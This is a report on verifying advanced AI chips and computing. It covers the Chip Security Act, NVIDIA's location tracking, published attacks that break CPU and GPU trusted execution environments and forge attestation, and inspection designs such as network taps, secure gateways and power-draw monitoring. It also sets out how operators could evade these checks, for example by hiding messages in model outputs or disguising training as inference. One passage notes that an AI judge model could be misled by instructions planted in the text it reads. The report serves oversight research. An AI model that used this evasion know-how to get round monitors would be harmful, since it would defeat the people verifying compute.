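The Chip Security Act would require some form of location check for advanced US chips sent abroad. It was not yet law on 8 December 2026. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by voice vote on 26 March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). Its supporters then worked to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

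The text of that bill, the US House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), came out on 8 December without a bill number. *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), citing Bloomberg, lists the Chip Security Act among the bill's three chip measures. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the House could vote within days. The Senate would also have to pass the bill, and the president would have to sign it.

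The Act does not necessarily require delay-based checks. An official draft from July 2025, the US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), allows several mechanisms:

- regular on-site audits at the approved destination
- regular certification by a US-headquartered company that it still controls all the chips
- delay-based checks through a trusted landmark
- other methods that the Commerce Department accepts

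Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the committee's March 2026 version of the bill gives the department up to a year after enactment to impose a requirement. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, also objects that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced. An operator with advance notice could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrived.

### What NVIDIA has released

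NVIDIA offers monitoring software called Fleet Intelligence, which it presented in December 2025 as optional for data centres. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it will require the software at "neoclouds" (companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States, as part of an expansion of its export compliance programmes. Voltgrid News reports that the software covers more than 100,000 GPUs and lets customers verify their chips' identity and location for BIS audits. It also reports that NVIDIA gave no start date for the requirement.

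It is less clear how the software establishes a location. NVIDIA's technical introduction describes an open-source program that reports each GPU's health and settings, with daily attestation of its firmware, but no location check. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the service uses server data and communication delays to establish location. Without details of the landmarks, the signing key and the calculation, outsiders can't tell whether a dishonest operator could fool the service.

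Fleet Intelligence also limits attestation to Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs. It can monitor the older Hopper GPUs, but it doesn't use their ability to sign evidence. A location check that relied on its attestation would miss every H100 and H200.

### Objections and replies

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a member of Congress who co-sponsors the Act, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the representatives put nothing in writing and that NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment. Foster has an interest in the bill, but NVIDIA now offers its customers a free tool for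 verifying their chips' locations, which makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible.

A better objection, made in the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, is that location features could make the chips less secure. The R Street Institute also warns that a network path into the TEE would defeat the TEE's purpose. New firmware would add to the trusted computing base, and a flaw in it could expose customers' work. But a GPU in confidential mode already signs nonces from outside parties during attestation, while software outside the GPU carries the messages. A location check could work the same way, without giving the TEE its own network connection.

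Attackers would also target the landmarks. Knocking them offline would leave chips unchecked but would not make a distant chip look near. A hacked landmark could report false times, which is a reason to use several landmarks and compare their results.

NVIDIA has also campaigned against "kill switches", which would let someone disable a chip remotely. The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the Act, replies in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill's text cannot be read as requiring kill switches or geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside a set area. For data centres with no internet connection, the CAIS Action Fund suggests on-site audits.

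The registry is a bigger privacy concern than the timing. The timing reveals which chip replied, when, and roughly how far it is from the landmark, but nothing about the data on the chip. The registry would show how much computing power each company owns and where, which competitors and foreign intelligence services would like to know. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes a less intrusive method, in which machines sold together regularly confirm that they are still near each other. A smuggler could pass this check only by moving the whole group.

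None of these methods shows who is using a chip, an objection that Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* raised soon after the bill appeared. A Chinese company could rent GPUs in Malaysia that never leave their approved building. The Commerce Department has separate rules on remote access, and *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that NVIDIA plans to apply them worldwide. Enforcing them depends on cloud companies knowing who their customers are.

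## How the hardware's guarantees have been broken

Joint tests, AI passports and delay-based location checks all depend on a chip keeping its signing key secret. Joint tests and AI passports also depend on the chip keeping the machine's owner out of protected memory. Researchers have broken both protections on real servers, and Unmitigated Risk lists new breaks in every year from 2023 to 2025.

The remedy depends on how a break works. The maker can usually correct a software or firmware flaw with an update. A side channel leaks secrets through a by-product of the computation, such as the time it takes or the power it draws. A physical attack requires someone to handle the machine, usually its memory. The diverted connections described earlier are a problem in the protocol rather than the chip.

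### Firmware flaws

In November 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed what *Mior* (2026) describes as a software-only attack on AMD's SEV-SNP. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the attacker needs control of the hypervisor and the BIOS (the firmware that starts the server), plus a device such as a graphics card. An ordinary host has all of these.

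The flaw affects the table that records which virtual machine owns each page of memory. The researchers used it to read and change a confidential virtual machine's memory, and succeeded in all 1,000 attempts. They also got the chip to sign reports that gave a malicious virtual machine the measurement of a harmless one. An institute that checked such a report would have found a genuine signature and the expected measurement, and then sent its questions to the wrong program.

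The team tested one processor, the EPYC 9135, and thinks the two previous generations may also be vulnerable. AMD's threat model assumes that the host may tamper with the BIOS, so SEV-SNP should stop this attack. AMD lists corrected firmware dated 12 August, but it planned to give server makers the full platform update only in December, and customers then have to get it from their server maker. Some of the same researchers had corrupted this table with two earlier attacks, RMPocalypse and Fabricked, and the fix for Fabricked does not stop Mior.

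### Side channels

Skyfall, an attack published the same week by a team from ETH Zurich and Google, lets a malicious hypervisor recover data that an AMD processor leaves in its cache, a small, fast memory inside the CPU. The Hacker News reports that the team recovered a disk-encryption key from a test virtual machine. In the three-party test, a key like that could unlock the weights or the questions. The researchers altered the virtual machine to make the key easier to capture, but they say a real attacker could succeed without this change. *SKYFALL* reports that the attack also exposed decrypted updates to AMD's microcode, the lowest-level instructions in the processor.

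AMD has issued a microcode fix for Skyfall too. But the attack builds on leaks made public in July 2025 and exploits gaps in the fixes for them. Side channels are hard to close completely because many come from the shortcuts that make processors fast.

Customers sometimes have to act as well. The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026) reports that customers must patch their operating systems, then stop and restart their virtual machines. The flaws could leak data between programs in the same virtual machine, which matters if the institute's test code runs alongside the developer's model.

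Model weights can leak this way too. Unmitigated Risk's timeline includes HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted weights by watching how encrypted data changed, without decrypting it. The host can also see the size and timing of every transfer to the GPU, a side channel that requires no flaw.

### Physical attacks on memory

A server's main memory is in removable modules outside the CPU's package. An interposer, a small circuit board placed between a module and its socket, lets an attacker observe or interfere with all the data passing between them. Encryption is meant to make this useless, but server TEEs use a weaker form of encryption than the earliest TEEs did.

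As Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, explain, Intel made this change to raise the amount of memory it could encrypt from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. In simplified form, the CPU now computes:

ciphertext = E(key, address, data)

Nothing in this formula changes over time. If a program writes the same value to the same address twice, the ciphertext is the same, so an observer can recognise repeated values. An old ciphertext still decrypts correctly, so the CPU can't check whether it is reading the latest value. The encryption between the CPU and the GPU avoids both problems because it numbers every message.

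Five attacks since late 2024 have targeted server memory. The table draws on SecurityWeek for BadRAM, Keysight (2025) and The Hacker News (2025) for WireTap and Battering RAM, and *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) for the most recent attack. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of memory.

| Attack | Products | Equipment | What the researchers obtained | Makers' response |
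|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM, 2024 | AMD's TEE | $10 | Access to protected memory | Stricter checks at start-up |
| WireTap, 2025 | Intel SGX, DDR4 | About $1,000 | SGX attestation keys | Intel: out of scope |
| Battering RAM, 2025 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, DDR4 | Under $50 | Reading and changing SGX memory, false AMD attestation | Intel: out of scope |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, other signing keys on AMD | Intel and AMD: out of scope |
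| DDRop, 2026 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, DDR5 | $159 in parts | TDX memory, false TDX measurements | Researchers told Intel and AMD before publication |

Earlier work put the cost of tapping server memory at around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues did it for under $1,000 with second-hand equipment. Their attack also requires control of the operating system, which the machine's owner already has. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes it as a three-minute attack.

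Repairs have not lasted long. After BadRAM, makers tightened the checks that run at start-up, according to HEAL Security's *New Battering RAM Attack Bypasses Latest Defenses*. The Battering RAM device passes these checks by behaving normally during start-up, its inventors say in OffSeq's *New $50 Battering RAM Attack Breaks Intel and AMD Cloud Security Protections*. On recent AMD chips, an option called ciphertext hiding stops the hypervisor, but not an interposer, from seeing memory even in encrypted form. With this option available, Chuang and colleagues still extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, running in a confidential virtual machine. OpenSSL's programmers had written that code so that its timing would reveal nothing.

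DDRop makes the CPU accept old data as current. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that it is the first interposer attack to tamper with DDR5 memory rather than only observe it. In TDX's default mode, De Meulemeester and colleagues could read another virtual machine's memory. TDX's optional integrity mode, which Intel had recommended as a defense against attacks like Battering RAM, prevents this. But even in that mode, the researchers could give their own virtual machine the measurement of a trusted one, and the CPU signed that measurement.

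### Attacks that involve GPUs

Breaking the CPU's attestation can be enough to defeat a confidential GPU. Chuang and colleagues passed NVIDIA's attestation with a report from a GPU in a different computer, while running a language-model interface with no TEE protection. The GPU's report was genuine, but the researchers had forged the CPU evidence that should have tied the report to the right GPU. Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves* reports that the researchers told NVIDIA in June 2025 and NVIDIA acknowledged the issue.

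There is less evidence about direct attacks on GPUs. *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026) describes GDDRHammer and GeForge, two attacks that corrupt a GPU's memory by repeatedly accessing nearby memory cells. The researchers used GeForge on an RTX 3060 to gain full control of the host computer, and they said both attacks could do the same through an RTX 6000. These results are only weak evidence against confidential mode, because the attacks let a program on the GPU take over the host, while the developer in the three-party test is worried that the host will read weights on an H100.

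The links to the GPU may be a more promising target. Gu and colleagues found that data cross between the CPU and GPU by several paths, each with its own format and mechanism, which gives an attacker more possible weaknesses to exploit. A newer approach encrypts the connection itself. AMD's *PCIe Specification Issues* lists flaws in the standard for this encryption that could deliver data to the wrong recipient, though the severity scores shown are only 1.8 out of 10.

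### How a stolen key produces a valid passport

Suppose the server in the sample passport had an Intel CPU, and the host had extracted the attestation key from any genuine Intel server. The host could then use an unprotected machine to sign a quote containing the approved measurement and the host's own public key. The quote would pass the developer's and the institute's checks because the attestation key's certificate leads back to Intel's root key. They would then encrypt the weights and the questions with the host's public key, and the host could decrypt both.

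It can also forge the passport by copying in the agreed hashes, changing the score from 412 to 480, adding a report from a GPU elsewhere, and signing everything with the job key. Every check in the sample passport would pass, and the transparency log would permanently record a false result.

A stolen key is more dangerous than a false measurement of the kind Mior and DDRop produce. In those attacks, the host needs the tampered machine to sign each false quote, whereas a thief can copy a stolen key to any number of machines or sell it.

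Compromising one machine can also expose a secret that many machines share. Chuang and colleagues attacked one node of Secret, a blockchain network that uses SGX to keep contracts private, and obtained the master key for the entire network. A developer that releases the same decryption key to hundreds of servers faces a similar risk, because one compromised server would expose the model weights.

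### What updates and revocation can repair

When a maker fixes its firmware, new quotes show the new version, and relying parties can refuse quotes that show an older one. If someone has stolen a key, the maker can revoke the key's certificate by adding it to a public list, and attestation verifiers that check the list will reject quotes signed with that key.

| Problem | Firmware update | Revocation |
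|---|---|---|
| Firmware flaw, such as Mior | Works once hosts install it and relying parties refuse older versions | Needed only for keys that someone may have stolen |
| Key stolen from a known machine | Does not help | Stops new quotes from passing |
| Key stolen from an unknown machine | Does not help | Nobody knows which certificate to revoke |
| Weak memory encryption | Cannot change the encryption circuits | Would have to cover every affected processor, including honest hosts' |
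| Weights or questions already copied | Does not help | Does not help |

Relying parties also have to decide when to start refusing old firmware. Refusing it as soon as a fix exists locks out honest hosts whose server makers have not yet supplied the fix, but if relying parties wait, a dishonest host can keep exploiting the flaw.

TEE.fail is much harder to repair than Mior. Chuang and colleagues extracted keys from machines that Intel's attestation rated "UpToDate", so a relying party could not have detected the problem from the evidence. Intel has indicated that a microcode update cannot change the memory encryption. Giving an affected chip a new key would not help either, since its owner could extract that one too. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the fourth and fifth generations of Xeon Scalable processors and the Xeon 6 as affected, so revoking all of these chips would shut down much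 of the confidential computing that runs on Intel hardware.

Vendors also stop updating old chips. AMD's *Memory Aliasing Vulnerability* (2026) confirms that two old processor families will get no fix for a newly reported flaw because AMD no longer supports them. Probably nobody is running confidential AI on those chips, but today's servers will eventually lose support too.

### Are physical attacks out of scope?

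Intel and AMD reply that their TEEs were never meant to stop someone with physical access. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no plans to mitigate TEE.fail. Intel (2025) takes the same position on WireTap and Battering RAM, and cites a 2021 publication in which it explained the limits of its memory encryption. It adds that relying parties "should understand the physical protection properties of the platforms they are trusting".

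This is a reasonable answer when a reputable cloud company with no stake in the result hosts the machine. The company controls who enters the building, and it would lose customers if an employee were caught with an interposer. Some risk remains, and De Meulemeester and colleagues list rogue technicians, tampering during delivery, and governments that compel access. An institute might accept those risks for its questions, but a developer might not accept them for weights that interest a foreign intelligence service.

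The Gemini pilot was less clear-cut because Google was both the host and the developer, so AVERI had only Google's reputation to rely on against a physical attack.

The makers' reply fails when the machine's owner is the party under suspicion. A customer who runs a leased model on its own servers can open them in private and take as long as it likes. So can a developer that attests its training to a regulator, or a state that attests its training to a rival. At these prices, the equipment would cost almost nothing compared with the value of the weights.

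Chuang and colleagues found services with this problem. BuilderNet, part of the Ethereum blockchain's infrastructure, uses TDX so that users don't have to trust its machines' operators, and it handles millions of dollars a month. They showed that a dishonest operator could extract BuilderNet's secrets and profit without detection. Research designs for AI can have the same problem. Chantasantitam and colleagues assume that an attacker controls the host machine, but also that the Intel CPU and the H100 work as described.

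One response is to accept quotes only from a list of CPUs that someone has confirmed are in a secure building. Intel supports this by letting platform owners identify their machines during attestation, and several blockchain services are adopting such lists. A key stolen from a machine that isn't on the list is then useless. But the parties again have to trust whoever guards the building, which they had hoped to avoid.

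Better hardware could eventually help. *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* (Amir, 2026) reports that AMD is building protection into its silicon against attacks through the back of the chip. The feature appears to be for AMD's Versal chips, not its server processors, and it would not protect the connection to separate memory modules.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that hardware for checking treaties does not have to be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves evidence, much as in international nuclear inspections. Current servers do not meet even this standard. The DDRop researchers read a victim's memory and then restored the original data, and the victim's attestation status did not change. Parties who distrust the machine's owner therefore also need evidence that does not come from the chip.

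### Trust in the chip maker and its suppliers

*ZTEE*, by the blockchain infrastructure company Flashbots, describes how a chip can be compromised before it reaches the data centre.

The signing key is one weak point. If the maker generates the key outside the chip and writes it in, the maker can keep a copy. A chip that generates its own key from electrical noise avoids this, provided nobody can read the key afterwards. Up to ten parties may also have access to a chip before the buyer receives it, during steps such as packaging and testing.

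The attestation service is also a weak point. It could certify a key that doesn't belong to any protected chip, and users would have no way to tell.

Someone could also add a hidden circuit that leaks keys. Finding it would require comparing the finished chip with a trustworthy blueprint, but chipmakers keep their blueprints secret. The public also can't audit the microcode behind SGX and TDX. The most advanced manufacturing process with openly published design files is a 130-nanometre process, while the most advanced processes overall are at around 2 nanometres. Flashbots estimates that even compared with a 28-nanometre chip, a 130-nanometre chip can cost 20 times as much and be 5 to 10 times worse in speed or power use. An AI chip that outsiders could fully inspect would therefore be far slower than an H100.

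A state checking US compliance with a treaty has more reason than the institute to fear a backdoor, because the US government has authority over the chip makers. Revocation does not protect against such a backdoor, because the makers decide which certificates to revoke.

### Cryptography built into the chip

A chip may use the same cryptographic methods for its whole life, even as they become less secure. According to Unmitigated Risk's timeline, Google found in February 2025 that AMD's processors used an insecure hash to check microcode signatures. This let an attacker load malicious microcode beneath a virtual machine that SEV-SNP was supposed to protect.

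In the longer term, a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could forge the signatures on quotes by working out private keys from the public keys of the signature schemes now in common use. Intel plans to add cryptography designed to resist this, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*, but a chip whose signature scheme is fixed in hardware can't switch. An AI passport signed today might therefore become forgeable while people still rely on it. Recording the passport in a transparency log would help, because a forger who could imitate the old signature still could not backdate an entry in the log.

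Replacing a TEE design also takes years. LeMagIT's *Processeurs : Intel annonce la fin de son chiffrement historique* (2026) reports that the Xeon 7 will be the last Intel processor with SGX. TDX currently depends on an SGX enclave to sign its quotes, so Intel will need a different signer for later chips. Attestation verifiers will have to support both signers while older servers remain in use. Anyone who has built on SGX directly, as Akkus and Rimac did for their certificates, will have to move to another TEE.

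## How to check AI computing without trusting the chip

An inspector who can't rely on a chip's signature can still use their own equipment to measure the data entering and leaving a data centre through its cables. They can also measure the centre's electricity use, since every calculation draws power.

### Recording traffic at the boundary

Cankaya's 2026 working draft, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes a design based on the cables. The draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, and the design is meant for rival states that have agreed to limit AI. It assumes that the operator is a government secretly working with all its domestic companies to break the rules, and that the inspector is another such alliance that wants to steal the operator's weights.

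The design uses network taps, devices that copy the traffic on a cable. The inspector's taps sit on every link between a group of AI servers and the outside.

1. A tap hashes the traffic in small groups of packets and sends the signed hashes to the inspector. The operator keeps the traffic itself.
2. The operator compiles a manifest that links the hashes to jobs, such as a user's question and the model's reply.
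3. At any later time, the inspector picks some of the hashes at random.
4. The operator brings the matching traffic into a sealed audit room in its own data centre, along with the details needed to repeat the job.
5. Computers in the room confirm that the traffic matches the hashes, repeat the computation, and check whether the job followed the rules.
6. Only a short verdict leaves the room.

As with training records, the inspector holds all the hashes before choosing any to check, so a small random sample is enough.

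The taps handle the operator's secrets but belong to the inspector, so the operator needs to know that they send out only hashes. A passive splitter, made by fusing glass fibres together, gives the operator a copy of everything a tap sends. The operator recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic and compares them with what the tap sent.

A malicious tap could still hide a message in the timing or wavelength of its light. To remove any such message, the operator's equipment receives the hashes and resends them with new light, on its own schedule. Another splitter returns a copy to the inspector's equipment, which checks that the operator didn't change the hashes. The two sides therefore don't need a processor that both trust, but they do both have to trust the splitters, which contain no electronics and which either side can inspect under a microscope.

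### Inside the audit room

Neither side would accept a verdict from the other's computers. The room therefore holds at least three separate clusters, one trusted by the operator, one by the inspector and one by a third party, with hardware and software from different suppliers. Every cluster receives the same inputs, and a verdict leaves the room only if all the clusters agree.

Each party will probably need commercial AI chips to repeat the work quickly, and those chips might contain backdoors. Cankaya pairs the fast chips with a much simpler computer that the party trusts. The simple computer passes on the inputs but withholds the operator's declared result. A compromised chip can't fake a match with a result it hasn't received, so it has to do the calculation.

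A disagreement between clusters blocks the verdict and can also leak secret information. The inspector's cluster could signal one bit of it by deliberately giving a wrong answer, so the parties have to agree beforehand how many faults they will tolerate.

A failed check is hard to interpret because the cause could be cheating, a software mistake or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory. Cheaters have little to fear if inspectors excuse every mismatch as a malfunction, but treating them all as violations will produce false alarms that destroy the agreement. Cankaya wants the parties to agree on a procedure for investigating failures but leaves its details open.

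Rules about how people use a model make this worse. For example, another AI model in the room might judge the replies to enforce a ban on AI-assisted fraud. That model will make mistakes, and the text it reads may contain instructions written to mislead it. A cheater could then pass off real violations as false alarms.

Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the room. Cankaya estimates that 100 GPUs in a fleet of 200,000 could produce about 11,000 proofs a day for a 13-billion-parameter model. If every proof succeeded, the inspector could be 95% confident that the operator had misreported fewer than 0.028% of that day's requests. However, current proof systems use whole-number arithmetic, so they don't exactly reproduce the rounding on AI chips, and most require the operator to publish the model's architecture.

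### Guards, jammers and memory checks

The taps are useless if the operator can communicate with its servers some other way, such as by radio, by sound or through the power cables. Cankaya's design therefore needs guards, inspections, shielding and jammers to keep hidden channels below a few kilobits per second, since blocking them completely is probably impossible.

An optional check looks for spare memory that a secret job could use. The inspector fills the servers' memory with random data, which can't be compressed, then requests pieces of it from unpredictable positions. Reading from main memory takes about 100 nanoseconds, while reading from even a very fast solid-state drive takes several microseconds. An operator that had moved the random data to a drive to make room for a secret job would answer late. Filling the main memory of a few hundred chips would take tens of minutes, and the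 operator would lose that working time. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that an inspector can use such timing to tell one server's memory from its neighbour's.

Cankaya thinks governments and companies will accept such a system only if it costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. It also has to work with existing AI chips, because a new chip takes years to develop.

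### Hidden messages in ordinary traffic

An operator could run a secret job and smuggle out the results in normal-looking packets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a Secure Gateway Device designed to stop this. The device would sit just inside the data centre, after the point where the outside network's encryption ends.

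The sender of a packet can choose some of the values in its header, including a port number. A sender who uses port 5000 to mean 0 and port 5001 to mean 1 can send one hidden bit with each connection. At 1,000 connections a second, that is about 10 megabytes a day. The gateway replaces these values with random ones and restores the originals when a reply arrives.

A party that supplied the random numbers alone could hide messages in them too, so the operator and the inspector generate them together in a procedure called a coin flip. Each side commits to a secret number, both reveal their numbers, and the gateway combines the two. Neither side can steer the result, because each chose its number before seeing the other's. The gateway also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, which removes most messages hidden in their timing, and it hashes the packets' contents for the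 inspector.

The largest remaining channel is the text that the model writes. If the audit room tolerates small rounding differences, it must sometimes accept more than one possible next word, and the operator can encode a message in the choice. Cankaya and colleagues put this channel at about 0.1 bits per token. With 200,000 GPUs each producing 2,000 tokens a second, the total is:

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

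That is enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes that every GPU writes replies at full speed and that the cheater controls all of them. Faked hardware failures could carry only about a thousand bits a day.

The inspector could also misuse the hashes to guess the contents of short messages. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that one specialised chip could guess meaningful sequences of up to about seven tokens within a month. They recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message, or covering many packets with one hash.

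Storage would not be a serious obstacle. By one deliberately high estimate, a data centre with 100,000 GPUs would have to store up to 1,260 petabytes of outgoing traffic a year. The disks would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre.

Nobody had built the gateway when the paper appeared, although similar taps already monitor stock exchanges and military networks. The gateway makes it hard to get a secret job's results out, but it does not stop the job from running, and a job whose useful result was a few words long could still succeed.

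### The cost of exact recomputation

Exact recomputation would close the channel in the model's replies, but it could burden every job, including legitimate ones. The maths library, the compiler and the links between chips would all have to behave identically each time, or the results would not match. Operators would have to freeze their software or retest it after every update, and they might move important work to unmonitored machines instead.

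Cankaya argues that the burden is small for inference, because most of the arithmetic already gives identical results under the same conditions. The exceptions are operations that add numbers in whatever order the processors finish, and operators can avoid these. Operators must also record the chip type, the weights, the software versions, how they split the model between chips, and the batch size. Only the batch size, a single number, changes while the model is running.

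Commercial practice gives this reply some support. The AI developer DeepSeek released software in 2026 that gives identical results at any batch size, reportedly with little loss of speed. The audit room also would not need the same chips as the operator, because software can imitate their rounding. Cankaya has demonstrated this with Qwen3 4B, a small model, but the program was not built for speed.

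The reply is much less convincing for training, which can occupy thousands of chips for months while engineers keep changing the software. Neither paper demonstrates exact recomputation on that scale. The taps also suit inference better, because they record the text entering and leaving a group of servers. To cover training, the inspector would have to enclose the whole training cluster or tap the much faster links between its chips.

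### Accounting for the chips' time

An inspector can also compare the work an operator declares with the work its chips could have done. Suppose an operator has 8,192 H100s and declares that it trained one model in the past 30 days, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token. Suppose also that each H100 averages 4 × 10^14 operations a second, about 40% of its advertised peak for 16-bit arithmetic.

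| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Declared work | 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) | 6.3 × 10^24 operations |
| Chip time needed | 6.3 × 10^24 ÷ (4 × 10^14) ÷ 3,600 | 4.4 million hours |
| Chip time available | 8,192 × 24 × 30 | 5.9 million hours |
| Time left to explain | 5.9 million − 4.4 million | 1.5 million hours |

The operator may have an innocent explanation for the remaining 1.5 million hours, such as breakdowns, failed experiments or serving customers, but it has to provide evidence. At the assumed speed, those hours would be enough to train a second model with about 24 billion parameters on the same data.

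Even if the operator accounts for all of it, the inspector's measurements will still have some error. An error of 10% of the cluster's total capacity would be 590,000 hours, or about 8.5 × 10^23 operations. That could hide the training of a model with about nine billion parameters on the same 15 trillion tokens.

The assumed speed matters even more. If the chips really averaged 5 × 10^14 operations a second, the declared training took only 3.5 million hours, which leaves 2.4 million hours unexplained instead of 1.5 million. An operator can therefore hide work by understating how fast its chips ran. The inspector can limit this by timing the operator as it repeats part of the declared job on the same chips.

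### How much work a power meter can miss

A power meter on the supply cable seems well suited to this kind of accounting because every operation uses energy, but the amount per operation varies widely. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how much computation an operator could hide from such a meter. On an NVIDIA A100, the generation before the H100, the energy per operation ranged from 0.79 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for 8-bit arithmetic on zeros to 19.5 picojoules for 32-bit arithmetic on numbers chosen to use as much energy as possible.

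Even if the inspector knows that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, each operation could have taken anything from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, depending mainly on the numbers being multiplied. The inspector has to allow for the higher figure. An operator whose declared work really takes the lower one saves 1.09 picojoules per operation. A hidden 8-bit operation can take as little as 0.51, so each declared operation frees enough energy for about two hidden ones:

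hidden operations ≤ (declared operations × uncertainty in energy per operation + uncertainty in idle energy) ÷ energy per hidden operation

The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free. Kimpson and colleagues combined the two limits and calculated the most work an operator could hide, as a share of the chip's peak 16-bit capacity. The conditions in each row of the table also apply to the rows below it.

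| What the inspector knows or assumes | Most work that could be hidden |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 116% |
| Its energy use, from repeating it at the same clock speed | 34% |
| The hidden work resembles one of two measured pieces of a language model | 7.1% |
| The chip was never cold and idle | 5.9% |

The first figure can exceed 100% because 8-bit operations run up to twice as fast as 16-bit ones. It is also pessimistic, since it assumes every factor takes the value that most favors the cheater. In a test, Kimpson and colleagues ran an honest job and a cheating job that used the same total energy, and the cheating job hid work equal to 41% of the chip's capacity.

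The lower figures depend on knowing the clock speed, and no deployable method can yet measure it without trusting the operator. If the clock speed is unknown, repeating the declared work barely helps, and the limit stays near 100%.

These results suggest that a 10% error in the accounting example would be optimistic. The example's H100s run at about 40% of their peak, so a 10% error is about 4% of peak capacity, which is below the strictest A100 figure. The comparison is rough because the study measured individual A100s with their own energy counters instead of an outside meter, and gives no formula for a whole data centre.

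### Recognising training from its electrical pattern

Some rules would restrict training but allow inference, so an inspector may only need to know which one a chip is doing. Unlike inference, training regularly updates the model's weights. Each update mostly moves data in and out of memory, so the chip briefly draws less power, and a fast sensor can detect the dip.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current sensor around the power cables of one H200. They made 930 five-second recordings at ten million samples a second, covering 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. A classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including for models absent from its training data.

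A simpler source of evidence is the chip's own readings, such as power, temperature and memory use. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) collected nine such readings once a second over 1,404 runs on nine models of NVIDIA GPU. Its classifier told training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy, but wrongly flagged 3.06% of the runs that were not training. At that rate, if 8,192 chips were all doing honest inference, the classifier would flag about 250 of them in each round of checks.

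These readings pass through software that the operator controls, so a dishonest operator could invent them or replay old ones. Rahman and Tajdari therefore assume that future hardware will protect the readings, which again requires trusting the chip. Their method is more useful to a cloud company that wants to check its own customers, because a customer can't alter the company's readings. A current sensor avoids the problem, but someone has to install it on each GPU's power cable and guard it.

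### When the operator disguises the work

Rahman and Tajdari tried 20 families of disguise, such as slowing the chip down, mixing training with other work and imitating cryptocurrency mining. They tested the classifier on each family after training it on the others. It scored below 90% on five families, and its accuracy on the hardest cases was 43% to 87%.

The most effective disguise mixes short LoRA updates with long stretches of real inference. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier caught this disguise in 48% to 88% of recordings when trained only on other disguises. They then added a rule that flags the brief power dip during each update, which raised detection to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69% compared with ordinary full fine-tuning. Gargiulo and Kulp tested only four disguises, so an operator with time to experiment might find a better one.

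*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a method in which an inspector records the chip's supply current while it does only the declared work, and later flags anything that looks different. The inspector therefore doesn't have to anticipate how other work might be disguised. In 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200, this method flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training under five kinds of disguise. It also caught all 188 short bursts of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

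The reference recording is the weak point, because the operator controls the chip while the inspector records. Kimpson set the alarm threshold from 340 windows of declared work. Adding 18 windows of training raised the threshold so far that the monitor completely missed one disguised run. The monitor still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training, so testing it only on ordinary training would not have revealed the problem. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording and also test the monitor on disguised training. The experiment also used a very small model, with 168 million parameters, and the disguises were not designed to beat this monitor.

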